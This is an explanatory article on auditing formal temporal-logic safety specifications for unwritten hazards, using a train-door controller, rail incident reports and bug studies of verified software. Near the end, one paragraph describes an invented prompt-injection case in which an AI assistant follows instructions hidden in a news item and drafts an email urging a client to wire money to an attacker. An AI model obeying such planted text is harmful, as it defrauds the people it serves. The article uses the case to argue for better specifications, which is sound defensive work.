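# Auditing formal safety specifications for hazards their authors never wrote down

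## Temporal-logic safety specifications and the hazards they can miss

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a computer system against a specification, which is a written description of how the system should behave. For systems meant to run indefinitely, such as train controllers and operating systems, engineers often write the specification in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing behaviour over time. This approach goes back to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Earlier work on program correctness dealt with programs that stop and return an answer, but Pnueli (1977) observed that an operating system that stops has usually gone wrong. Such a system is correct if it answers each request that arrives.

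A proof of this kind shows only that the system obeys its specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an article in the programming newsletter Computer Things, describes a function named "inc", for increment, that subtracts one. Its only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer, so the function is provably correct. Similarly, if a safety specification omits a hazard because its authors never thought of it, a system can satisfy the specification and still injure people.

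### Traces, propositions and formulas

An atomic proposition is a basic fact, true or false at each moment, that a specification can mention. Take a train with two of them: "moving" and "closed", the latter meaning that all the doors are closed. "Stopped" and "open" will serve as shorthand for their opposites. A trace is the record of one run, as the sequence of these facts from moment to moment. An ordinary station stop leaves this trace:

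moving, closed / stopped, closed / stopped, open / stopped, closed / moving, closed

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and defines a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

A temporal-logic formula is a compact way to pick out such a set. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, combines the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, implies) with four operators:

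| Operator | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p, "always" | p is true now and at every later moment | G closed: the doors never open |
| F p, "eventually" | p is true now or at some later moment | F open: the doors open at some point |
| X p, "next" | p is true at the next moment | X stopped: the train is at a stand one step from now |
| p U q, "until" | q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that | closed U stopped: the train does stop, and the doors stay closed until it has |

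Operators can be nested. For example, G F open means that at every moment, the doors will open at some later time, so they open again and again.

LTL describes the order of events but has no clock. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković use to check simulated circuits, adds numerical comparisons and time limits. Its atomic propositions are comparisons on measured signals, such as speed > 0, and each temporal operator has a time interval. For example, F[0,10] open means that the doors open within ten time units from now, and G[0,10] closed means that they stay closed for that whole period. U[a,b] likewise bounds the wait for its second condition. In one of Maler and Ničković's examples, a signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value of x must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL, the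 second requirement is G(trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1).

### Safety and liveness, hazard and loss

Informally, a safety property means that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define a safety property as one where every run that violates it reaches a definite point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property has no such point, because every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the formula closed U stopped combines the safety property that the doors do not open before the train has stopped with the liveness property that the train eventually stops.

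The technical word "safety" therefore describes the form of a statement and has little to do with whether anyone gets hurt. A passenger who dies because they cannot leave a burning carriage is the victim of a liveness failure, in which something good fails to happen. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property such as "the doors eventually open" into a safety property such as "the doors open within ten seconds", because the violation is final once ten seconds have passed. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) classifies all such real-time limits as safety properties.

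Favarò and Saleh (2016), in *Temporal Logic for System Safety Properties and Hazard Monitoring*, begin with the formula G ¬A, which means that the accident A never happens, and note that A needs a measurable meaning before anybody can use it. To get from an accident to something measurable, safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a loss as the loss of something that stakeholders value, such as a life or an aircraft, and a hazard as a system state that, together with some worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss. In their example, whether people die after a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material depends on the wind and on where the nearest city lies. The plant's engineers control the release but neither of those factors, so the release is the hazard. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the system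 ("the plant must not release dangerous materials"), which an author can try to put into logic.

### A train-door controller that meets its specification

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) uses an automatic train door controller to develop STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands as well as failed parts. The accidents to prevent are people falling from the train, being hit by a closing door, or being trapped during an emergency. Thomas derives three hazards from these accidents: doors close on a person in the doorway, doors open when the train is not in a station or not aligned with a platform, and people cannot get out in an emergency.

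Among the constraints he draws from the analysis is that the doors must remain closed while the train is in motion. In LTL this is G(moving → closed). Suppose that a specification's author writes this formula and stops there. Two propositions allow four combinations, and an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. The formula thus excludes a single combination, moving with open doors. Whenever the train stands still, anything goes. Each of these runs satisfies it:

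| What happens | Trace | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Fire breaks out and the doors stay shut | moving, closed / stopped, closed / stopped, closed / … | People cannot get out in an emergency |
| The train halts in a tunnel and the doors open | moving, closed / stopped, closed / stopped, open | Doors open away from a platform |
| The doors close on a passenger and the train leaves | stopped, open / stopped, closed / moving, closed | Doors close on a person |

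All three have close counterparts on real railways. The investigations concerned ordinary trains and did not cover formal specifications, so they are evidence about the hazards but not about verified software.

In May 2023, smoke and a smell of burning entered a London Underground train as it was leaving Clapham Common station. A passenger alarm stopped the train with two cars in the tunnel and four beside the platform, and the doors stayed closed. About 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out through the windows and the doors between cars, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Staff began to open the train's doors about four and a half minutes after it stopped. A few people reported minor injuries.

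Doors open in the wrong place more routinely. Metrorail, the Washington subway, reported 25 improper door operations in 2024, according to *Improper Door Operation* (2025) by its regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC). In one case a train stopped 191 feet short of its marker at Silver Spring station, with two and a half cars off the platform, and the operator opened the doors. In another, at Braddock Road, the doors on the side away from the platform stood open for about 51 seconds, and Metrorail learned of it only because a rider posted a photograph online.

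The closing-door case is worse because the danger continues after the train moves off. In November 2024, the doors of an Elizabeth line train closed on a passenger's hand at Ealing Broadway. According to RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026), the door system did not detect the hand, and the train dragged the passenger along the platform for about 12 metres. A trace built from that door system's signals would show a moving train with closed doors, which satisfies the formula.

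Another, cruder way to pass is to delete the code that opens the doors. The doors are then always closed, so "moving → closed" is always true and the proof takes one line, but everyone inside is shut in permanently. A train that never moves also passes, whatever position its doors are in. Logicians call this vacuity: the specification holds although one of its clauses has no effect on the result. A system that does nothing satisfies any specification made up only of prohibitions on what the system does, such as G(moving → closed). Computer Things makes the broader claim that such a system satisfies all safety properties, but the same article classifies deadlines as safety properties, and an idle system misses deadlines.

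### The specification gap

The specification gap is the set of behaviours that the system can produce, that satisfy the formula, and that nevertheless reach a hazard. In symbols, let B be the set of all runs the system can produce in the world, φ the formula, and tr(b) the trace that a run b leaves behind. Then

gap = { b in B : tr(b) satisfies φ, and b reaches a hazard }.

A run includes the smoke, the tunnel wall and the hand in the door, while its trace holds only what the atomic propositions record. The tunnel run in the table and the ordinary station stop given earlier have identical traces up to the opening of the doors. A train with a fire on board and its doors shut leaves the same trace as one waiting at a red signal. When a safe run and a dangerous run share a trace, any formula over those propositions that excludes the dangerous run also excludes the safe one, however it combines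 G, F, X and U.

A valid proof establishes that every run in B satisfies φ. Any hazardous run that remains possible therefore lies in the gap, and the proof does not show how many such runs there are. The gap depends on the machine as well as the formula. A mechanical lock that keeps the doors shut except at platforms removes runs from B, which narrows the gap without changing φ.

Whether a behavior is a hazard also depends on what people have agreed to count as a loss. Thomas rates doors that stay shut at a routine stop as "not hazardous" because nobody is hurt, but adds that the rating would change if the analysis covered inconvenience to passengers.

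### Four kinds of omission

Hazardous runs end up in the gap for different reasons, and the reasons call for different repairs.

Sometimes the author had all the necessary words and wrote no clause. The controller that never opens its doors is a case of this. Adding G F open would exclude it, using only the existing propositions. (The addition would do little for passengers in a fire, since "eventually" in LTL sets no time limit.)

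In other cases the specification's vocabulary lacks the needed fact. Neither "moving" nor "closed" records whether the train is aligned with a platform, whether there is an emergency, or whether the doorway is clear. Fixing this requires a new proposition, and usually a new sensor to supply its value. Thomas makes the same point about the controller. Nobody can design it to give only safe commands if it lacks the values of the conditions that make a command hazardous. Some facts cannot be added this way. Computer Things describes proofs about programs that pad text to a given width. The proofs cover the number of characters in the output, but users want columns that look aligned on the screen, which depends on the font and the person looking.

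An environment assumption can also be false. Most proofs guarantee the system's behaviour only if the outside world behaves in a certain way. If it doesn't, the system can do something unsafe without violating its specification. At Dunn Loring station near Washington in May 2019, a Metrorail train pulled out with its doors open, which an interlock was supposed to prevent. *Final Report of Investigation A&I E19252* (2019), by WMATA, the transit authority that runs Metrorail, traces the event to a worn copper part in the driver's controller, which broke, touched a neighbouring circuit and produced a false "all doors closed" signal. When the train reached 2 miles per hour, a second safeguard ordered the doors closed and applied the brakes. Nobody was hurt. A door controller proved correct on the assumption that this signal is accurate would have allowed the same departure.

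Lastly, the hazard may lie in a part of the system that nobody specified or proved. At Silver Spring, the automatic door function checked the train's position and kept the doors closed because the train had stopped short, but the operator then pressed the manual button. A perfect specification of the automatic function would have made no difference. In software, the equivalent parts are unverified libraries, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Together they make up the trusted computing base, the parts that a proof assumes work correctly.

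These kinds overlap, but the repair depends on someone noticing the problem, whichever kind it is. Programmers once proved binary search correct for whole numbers of any size and then ran it on machines whose integers overflow. Computer Things classes this as a wrong property but concedes that a false assumption describes it just as well. The hand at Ealing Broadway can also be described in two ways. Either the specification lacks a proposition for "doorway clear", or it assumes a door sensor good enough to detect fingers.

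An omission differs from a coding error, in which the program breaks a rule that the specification does contain. If the train moves with its doors open because a programmer reversed a test, the trace violates G(moving → closed), which is the kind of error verification is meant to catch. An omission also differs from an unsound proof, in which the code violates a formula that covers the hazard but the proof goes through anyway. This can happen because the proof checker has a bug, or because someone left in one of the "accept this statement without proof" shortcuts that most such tools offer. According to Computer Things, faults in the checker are far rarer than the other ways in which verified code goes wrong. Thomas, drawing on earlier literature, holds that most software-related accidents result from flawed requirements rather than faulty implementation. If he is right, much of the danger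 would remain even with better proofs.

### What an audit takes in and gives back

Favarò and Saleh describe verification as checking whether a model of the system satisfies a formula. An audit of the specification examines the formula itself and needs more material: the formulas, an account of what each atomic proposition physically measures, the environment assumptions, a statement of which parts the proof covers, a description of the system, and a list of losses that someone other than the formula's author can defend. The audit produces a list of dangerous behaviours that satisfy the formula, each with the hazard it leads to, the kind of omission that allows it, and a proposed repair.

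For the door controller the repairs might include these clauses, with placeholder time limits in seconds:

- G(¬aligned ∧ ¬emergency → closed)
- G(stopped ∧ emergency → F[0,30] open)
- G(stopped ∧ aligned ∧ obstructed → F[0,2] open)

Without the emergency exception in the opening clause, a train standing in a smoke-filled tunnel would have to keep its doors shut and also open them within thirty seconds. The train at Clapham Common, with two cars in the tunnel, came close to that situation. Thomas's table resolves the conflict in favour of opening, because the train's position no longer matters once it has stopped and there is an emergency. He also gives a logical test, which software can run, to flag any context in which both giving a command and withholding it lead to a hazard. Engineers then have to resolve the conflicts it flags.

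Successful verification covers every run of the model, but an audit offers no comparable guarantee. If auditors find no gaps, the specification may have none, or the auditors may have missed the same hazard its authors did.

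## What logic can and cannot reveal about a missing clause

Software can do part of an audit with no knowledge of trains or passengers. It can determine whether each clause contributed to a proof, which parts of a design the formulas leave unconstrained, and whether any system could satisfy the formulas. These checks use only the atomic propositions that the specification's author chose, which puts a hard limit on what they can find.

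### Runs that share a trace

Bacchiani (2026) writes in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* that a formula can refer to what happens in a system's states only through their labels, the atomic propositions true in each state. So if two runs leave the same trace, every formula over those propositions is true of both or false of both.

Let σ and σ′ be the traces of the two runs, with the same propositions true in both at every moment i. We prove, working from small formulas to large ones, that any formula φ holds at moment i of σ exactly when it holds at moment i of σ′.

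- If φ is a single proposition, its truth at i depends only on the list of true propositions at i, and the lists match.
- If φ is "not ψ" or "ψ and χ", its truth at i depends only on ψ and χ at i, where the traces already agree.
- If φ is X ψ, its truth at i depends only on ψ at i + 1.
- If φ is ψ U χ, it holds at i when χ holds at some moment j, no earlier than i, and ψ holds at every moment from i until just before j. The traces agree on ψ and χ at all those moments, so the same j works for both.

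F and G need no separate steps, since F ψ abbreviates "true U ψ" and G ψ abbreviates ¬F ¬ψ. The argument also applies to STL if the two traces have the same signal values at the same times.

This is why no formula over "moving" and "closed" can distinguish a burning train with its doors shut from one waiting at a red signal. An author could forbid both runs by requiring the doors to open within thirty seconds of every stop. People could then leave the burning train, but the doors would also open onto the tunnel wall at every long red signal, which is another hazard on Thomas's list.

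A new proposition helps only if its value differs between the two runs. A smoke detector in the driver's cab does not help if the fire is under the last car. But the proposition does not have to name the hazard. At Clapham Common a passenger alarm stopped the train, so a proposition for the alarm would have distinguished that run from an ordinary halt, although it would not have shown that smoke was the reason.

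### Clauses that do no work

Logic can reveal a good deal within the chosen vocabulary. One check is for vacuity. Let M be a system that satisfies a formula φ, let ψ be a part of φ, and write φ[ψ ← ξ] for φ with ψ replaced by ξ. Then ψ does not affect φ in M if M satisfies φ[ψ ← ξ] for every ξ. M satisfies φ vacuously if φ has such a part.

Nobody could try every ξ, but when ψ occurs only once in the formula, it is enough to replace it with whichever of "true" and "false" makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. The standard example is G(request → F grant), which means that every request is eventually followed by a grant. For "grant", the harder replacement is "false". F false can never hold, so the formula reduces to G ¬request, and the grant clause has no effect exactly when no request ever arrives. "Request" is on the left of the implication, so its harder replacement is "true", which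 gives G F grant. A device that issues grants in a fixed rotation, whether or not anyone asks, satisfies that formula and therefore satisfies the original vacuously. A model in which no request ever arrives usually contains a mistake, but the fixed rotation may be a perfectly good design.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa introduced the check in 1997. They reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. By their account, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure sums up one laboratory's experience with new designs. It suggests that authors often write clauses that turn out to do nothing, and it gives no estimate of how many clauses they leave out. The IBM method handled a restricted class of formulas,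 and in 1999 Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a much richer temporal logic. (Bacchiani applies the idea to policies that software learns by trial and error.)

For the train doors, the replacements in G(moving → closed) give G ¬moving, a train that never leaves, and G closed, doors that never open. Both are trivial ways of passing described earlier, and a vacuity check flags them. An ordinary train moves at some times and opens its doors at others, so it satisfies neither replacement and the check does not flag it, even though its passengers are still shut in if there is a fire.

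Engineers can also run a check of this sort before any system exists. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if some mutation simplifies it without changing its meaning, and shows that this happens exactly when every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously. Adding G(moving ∧ aligned → closed) to the door formula, for instance, makes it inherently vacuous, because the original clause already covers trains that are moving and aligned. The check finds surplus text. An author might learn from it that they wrote "moving" where they meant "stopped", but it cannot find a clause that nobody wrote, because that clause has no text to simplify.

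### Changing the system instead of the formula

Coverage checks come closer to finding a missing clause. They keep the formula fixed, change part of the system, and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on the part that was changed.

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, start from a definition by Hoskote and colleagues. Take a system that satisfies φ, one of its states s, and a signal q. The formula covers q in s if flipping the value of q in that one state makes φ false. A simple program can compute this by flipping the signal in each state in turn and rechecking. Here is the result for a small model of the train with three states:

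| State | After flipping "closed" | Does G(moving → closed) still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| moving, closed | moving, open | No |
| stopped, closed | stopped, open | Yes |
| stopped, open | stopped, closed | Yes |

The formula constrains the doors only while the train moves. All three hazardous runs in the earlier table pass through the uncovered states, and so does every normal station stop. The check does not flip "moving", because the door controller does not decide whether the train moves. Chockler and colleagues insist on separating inputs from outputs in this way, because the environment can set an input to any value and so it makes no sense to ask whether a specification constrains it. They also propose fixing a signal to one value throughout the design. If "closed" is fixed to true, the door formula still holds, even though the doors can never open.

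The tool only identifies the states that the specification doesn't cover. An engineer who sees this output will probably ask what the doors should do when the train is stationary, and may then consider platforms and emergencies.

In hardware, where engineers often know every input and output, such a check can lead directly to the missing clause. *Estimating Functional Coverage in Bounded Model Checking*, by Große, Kühne and Drechsler, demonstrates this on a memory cell that holds one bit. The cell satisfies its only property, which requires that whenever the "write enable" signal is on, the output at the next step equals the input. Their tool then adds a switch at the output, which can pass on either the true value or its opposite. It assumes that the property holds and tries to prove that the switch must be passing on the true value. The proof fails, with a counterexample in which "write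 enable" is off. The specification didn't require the cell to keep its stored bit in that case. Adding a property that the output stays the same while "write enable" is off closes the gap.

Große and colleagues then applied the method to a small processor with seven modules, and in four of them the existing properties left some output undetermined. For example, no property fixed the arithmetic unit's carry bit after a logical operation. The engineers left other behaviour open on purpose. The program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, returns to 0 after the highest address, 2047. The processor's specification did not define what should happen there and left it to programmers to avoid the overflow, so the engineers told the tool to exclude that state. They then reported 100 per cent coverage, a figure that rests on the environment assumption that no program runs past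 the last address.

*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (2007) presents a method that needs no design. As Große and colleagues describe it, the method searches for two traces that satisfy every property and differ in one output at one moment. "Stopped, closed" and "stopped, open" form such a pair for the door formula. Authors can mark the cases they mean to leave unspecified, so that the tool does not report them again. The five propositions of the fuller door specification give only 32 combinations at any moment, which a person can read through, but thirty propositions give more than a billion.

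Coverage has since moved from circuits to ordinary software. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) builds it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One of the paper's examples is a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list. The verifier proves that the search never reads outside the list, but the coverage analysis shows that this proof would hold however the return statements were changed, because the specification never required the search to return the right position.

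On four Dafny code bases with nearly 23,000 proof goals between them, the tool produced 707 warnings, and the median time per query changed by between −4 and 6 per cent. About three quarters of the warnings concerned redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious mistake was a contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms, which caused 69 warnings in one library. These numbers do not measure missing clauses, because the tool marks unconstrained code by highlighting it in the source and issues no warning. Tomb and Joshi add that the analysis can miss real gaps. It relies on the solver's list of facts used in the proof, and that list can include facts the proof did not need. (IronSpec, another tool for verified software, mutates the specification itself.)

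Low coverage may mean either that the specification is missing something or that the design contains redundant parts. High coverage can be more misleading. Chockler and colleagues describe a strict metric by Katz and colleagues, which a system passes only if its behaviour matches everything the specification allows. They reject it because they think a specification should be more abstract than the thing it specifies. The metric can also hide an omission from an auditor. If the door controller has no fire input and its specification describes it exactly, coverage is perfect even though both omit fire. Chockler and colleagues expect such shared omissions to be common, because a behaviour missing from the specification has probably also been overlooked by the designer, who often wrote the specification.

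### Whether any system could comply

Another check is whether a specification is realizable, meaning that some system could satisfy it whatever its environment did. The environment sets some of the propositions, called inputs, and the system sets the rest, called outputs. A strategy is a rule that picks the outputs at each moment based on the inputs received so far. The specification φ is realizable if there is a strategy whose outputs, for every sequence of inputs, combine with those inputs to form a trace that satisfies φ.

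Without their emergency exception, the door clauses G(¬aligned → closed) and G(emergency → X open) fail this test. If an emergency begins at one moment and the train is out of line with the platform at the next, the doors must then be both open and closed, which no strategy can achieve. Software can find this conflict even if nobody has imagined the evacuation at Clapham Common, and finding it prompts the author to add an exception for emergencies. The check can reveal the missing exception because the existing clauses require too much.

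A realizability check cannot detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. If a strategy satisfies a specification φ, it still works after someone deletes a clause, because every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies the shorter formula. Deleting clauses can therefore never make a realizable specification unrealizable, and a specification with no clauses is the easiest to realize. For example, G(moving → closed) passes the check by itself, and one way to realize it is to weld the doors shut.

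A missing assumption about the environment can make a specification impossible to satisfy. Suppose the doors must eventually close after every departure signal and must stay open while someone is in the doorway. If a passenger stands there forever, no controller can meet both requirements. An author would normally fix this by assuming that the doorway becomes clear again and again, and requiring the guarantee to hold only under that assumption. The result is an assume-guarantee formula, A → B, where A is the assumption and B is the guarantee.

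A formula that requires a guarantee only under an assumption A is also true whenever A is false, so a system can satisfy it by making A false. Suppose the assumption is G F(open ∧ ¬obstructed), meaning that the doors are open and unobstructed infinitely often, and the guarantee is G(emergency → F open). A controller that never opens the doors makes the assumption false and so satisfies the formula, even though passengers stay trapped inside during an emergency. A vacuity check catches this by replacing the guarantee with "false" and finding that the formula still holds.

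The author mistakenly put an output in the assumption. Writing G F ¬obstructed instead makes the assumption depend only on inputs, and a strategy that must work for every sequence of inputs cannot prevent the doorway from clearing. The problem can return when engineers verify the controller together with a physical model of doors and passengers, where a door that closes on someone's coat and holds it can keep the doorway obstructed permanently.

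### The dispute over completeness

All of these checks compare one formal object with another. The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith based a general argument against the phrase "proof of correctness" on this fact. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with the events of 5 October 1960, when the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers on duty doubted the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

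Smith argues that a program and its specification both describe the world through a model, which has to leave most things out to be usable. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, which he would prefer to call "relative consistency". It does not address the relation between the model and the world, and he writes that nobody has a theory of that relation. He sees no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have revealed the warning system's problem with the moon. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, takes the same view in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, where she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models."

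In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divide Smith's problem into a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, and a model gap, between the modelled environment and the real one. They argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed. People hold requirements they never state, and discover others only when they see the system behave. Krentsel and colleagues report that in their own requirements for a data store, they forgot to demand that it keep the values its users supply. A more detailed formal description of the environment is still a model, so it may also leave something out.

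The vocabulary argument supports part of this, but Smith's examples differ in kind. In one, a program must split a number C into factors A and B, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14. If the specification also rules out the number 1, the program may answer −1 and −14. The vocabulary already contains everything needed to state the missing clause, and a search for two permitted outputs from the same input could well print "1 and 14" next to "2 and 7", where a person would see the problem at once. But if the model has no term for the moon and the radar records the same signal for an echo and an attack, comparing formulas will not reveal the moonrise hazard. Ladkin's reply to Smith, *Limiting Program Verification*, mentions computer failures so subtle that only experience revealed them.

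Smith also asks the reader to write a contract for a refrigerator. The author might specify temperature, power, cost and volume and still forget to rule out a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. He concludes that no specification can include everything its author wants. This is surely true of refrigerators, but a safety specification only has to exclude a list of losses. The formula G ¬A, the starting point for Favarò and Saleh, is easy to write and omits no accident if A stands for every loss on the list. But no sensor reports A, so to prove the formula, engineers need a model of everything that can lead to an accident, including smoke, tunnel walls and trapped hands. Anything they leave out of that model does the same damage as a missing clause, so writing a complete formula moves the omission into the model.

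Advocates of formal guarantees can accept nearly all of this. Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that certifies that an AI system meets the specification within that model. The guarantee is relative to the model, which people can inspect. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower scope, limiting proofs to components and properties that engineers can specify and check independently. They would also write down the assumptions at each interface and have a component report "unknown" when an assumption fails. They concede that in open environments the link between physical observations and symbols is often incomplete.

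Smith grants that some domains, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, are regular enough to model comparatively well. He also says that trying to prove a program correct often reveals bugs. Krentsel and colleagues go further and describe a case in which both gaps close. If an 8-bit adder only has to return (x + y) mod 256, the specification can state this exactly and the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Both would need extending to cover the adder's timing, power consumption or behaviour when hot.

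A bounded guarantee can be complete, and its value depends on whether the dangers lie inside the boundary. For the adder, someone can simply decide whether they do, but a train's dangers exist whether or not its specification covers them.

*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) makes the case for better specification infrastructure, starting from an omission that looks easy to fix. In its invented but realistic example, an AI assistant at a financial firm summarizes a news item that contains hidden instructions, and drafts an email recommending that a client wire money to an attacker. The firm had no rule that text from the news feed may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations for action. Kumar and Jha argue that the firm could have expressed and enforced this rule, and that nobody wrote it because the field lacks a shared discipline for such work. They want specifications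 that domain experts can write, that separate teams can combine, and that take attackers into account.

This is a fair answer to Smith when the specification's existing vocabulary can express the missing clause. It is a weaker answer to the moonrise example. The rule looks obvious once the attack is known, and the scenario already describes the attack. Enforcing the rule also requires a new atomic proposition, computed by a program that decides which sentences recommend an action, and that program can make mistakes.

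Reviewers can also miss faulty formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. These figures come from a single benchmark, and the survey's main searches ended in May 2026, so current models may do much better. But the survey notes that such translators score high on syntax and low on meaning, so most of the faulty translations were probably well formed, and a reviewer cannot rely on a formula looking wrong. Even a perfect translation would still lack any clause missing from the English.

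Krentsel and colleagues warn that extra reviewers working from the same documents will examine the same premises more closely but supply no new evidence about the world. A reviewer of the door formula will think of fire only if they know something about tunnel fires or have read a report like the one on Clapham Common.

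## Bug studies of formally verified systems

Several research teams have searched for faults in software that already had a machine-checked proof. Some of the faults they found are clauses missing from the specification, and others show where else a verified system can go wrong.

Few of these systems have temporal-logic specifications. Many use contracts, which consist of a precondition that must be true before a piece of code runs and a postcondition that must be true when it finishes. Other projects write an abstract state machine, a simplified version of the system, and prove that the real program takes only steps that the simplified version allows. Both forms can have gaps, just as temporal formulas can.

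### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that each keep copies of the same data on several servers. The servers exchange messages according to a set of rules, called a protocol, that keeps the copies consistent even if machines crash. Programmers often make mistakes when they implement such protocols, and the three projects proved their implementations correct.

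The search took more than eight months. The team read the code, specifications and documentation, noted what each system assumed about its surroundings, and looked for ways to break those assumptions. They also built a fuzzer, a tool that exposes a program to awkward conditions. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and made the operating system return errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system they checked the others for it, and they tried bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

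| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification lets a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success after the prover crashes |
| Unverified interface code | 11 | In Chapar, one lost packet can block all later updates |

The interface code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Five of its eleven bugs concerned communication, three concerned disk operations, and three concerned limits on memory or message size. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang.

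Chapar's proof assumes a network that neither loses nor duplicates messages, but its interface code sends updates by UDP, a protocol that can do both. If a packet arrives twice, the receiving server applies an old update again and overwrites a newer one. A user can then read a reply and find that the request it answers is gone. As with the worn part at Dunn Loring, a valid proof relied on a false assumption about the environment.

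One of the three bugs involving limits came from a function in Verdi that was generated from proved code. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server trying to bring it up to date ran out of stack memory, the working space a program uses for nested function calls. The proof did not cover stack memory, an omission of vocabulary like that of a door specification with no proposition for fire.

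Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, despite looking specifically for them. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Of the 555 reports, 12 concerned the protocol, with at least one from each system. The team warns against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But finding no protocol bugs after such a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

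The bug in IronFleet's specification is a missing requirement that servers filter out repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, since it cannot tell whether the request or the answer was lost. If the servers don't recognise the repeat, a request to add one to a counter may add two. IronFleet's code did filter out repeats, but when the team changed seven lines to switch the filter off, the program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of IronFleet's example application, a counter, and proved that the combined specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value.

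IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification lacked this guarantee but disputed that it was a bug. They already knew about the gap and did not consider the guarantee part of linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, which means roughly that the servers together behave like a single server. An application could also filter out repeats itself. The developers responded by adding a comment to the code. Whether the study found 16 bugs or 15 therefore depends on what users may reasonably expect of such a system, which the proof cannot establish.

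MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the paper, lists similar disagreements elsewhere. In FSCQ, a verified file system, the specification for one disk-saving operation did not match what some users expected, and another part of the specification left open which error codes the system should return. The notes add that unverified systems probably have bugs in their interface code too, so the eleven shim bugs are not a side effect of verification.

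The other specification bug was in a Chapar example program for sharing photos. One of its assertions repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the assertion could never fail.

The tool bugs are cases of unsound proof rather than omission. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's report before the line about a prover crash, so after a crash it would accept any program, even one that asserted "false". The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues found the serious tool bugs in this kind of supporting code and none in the core of a verifier. However, they had excluded the core from their search, so the study provides little evidence of how often it fails.

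The team turned its methods into a testing kit called PK. It fuzzes the interface code separately and checks that the verifier rejects programs known to be wrong. It also disables random parts of the implementation and repeats the proof, much like the coverage checks described earlier. In three IronFleet functions, which developers had to select, PK needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the filter for repeated requests and still passed the proof.

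PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the always-true assertion and a fault that made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it. Since the team built PK after finding these bugs, the score does not show how well PK would do on a new system.

### The CompCert compiler

CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into processor instructions, and it comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result under the C standard, so if its compiled versions print different results, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM.

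The team found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to part of the front end. Two further bugs produced instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor set no limit on that number because its developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject oversized values, which it did. The team also found "a handful of crash errors". Fonseca and colleagues put the total for CompCert at 11, but the team's own paper gives no total.

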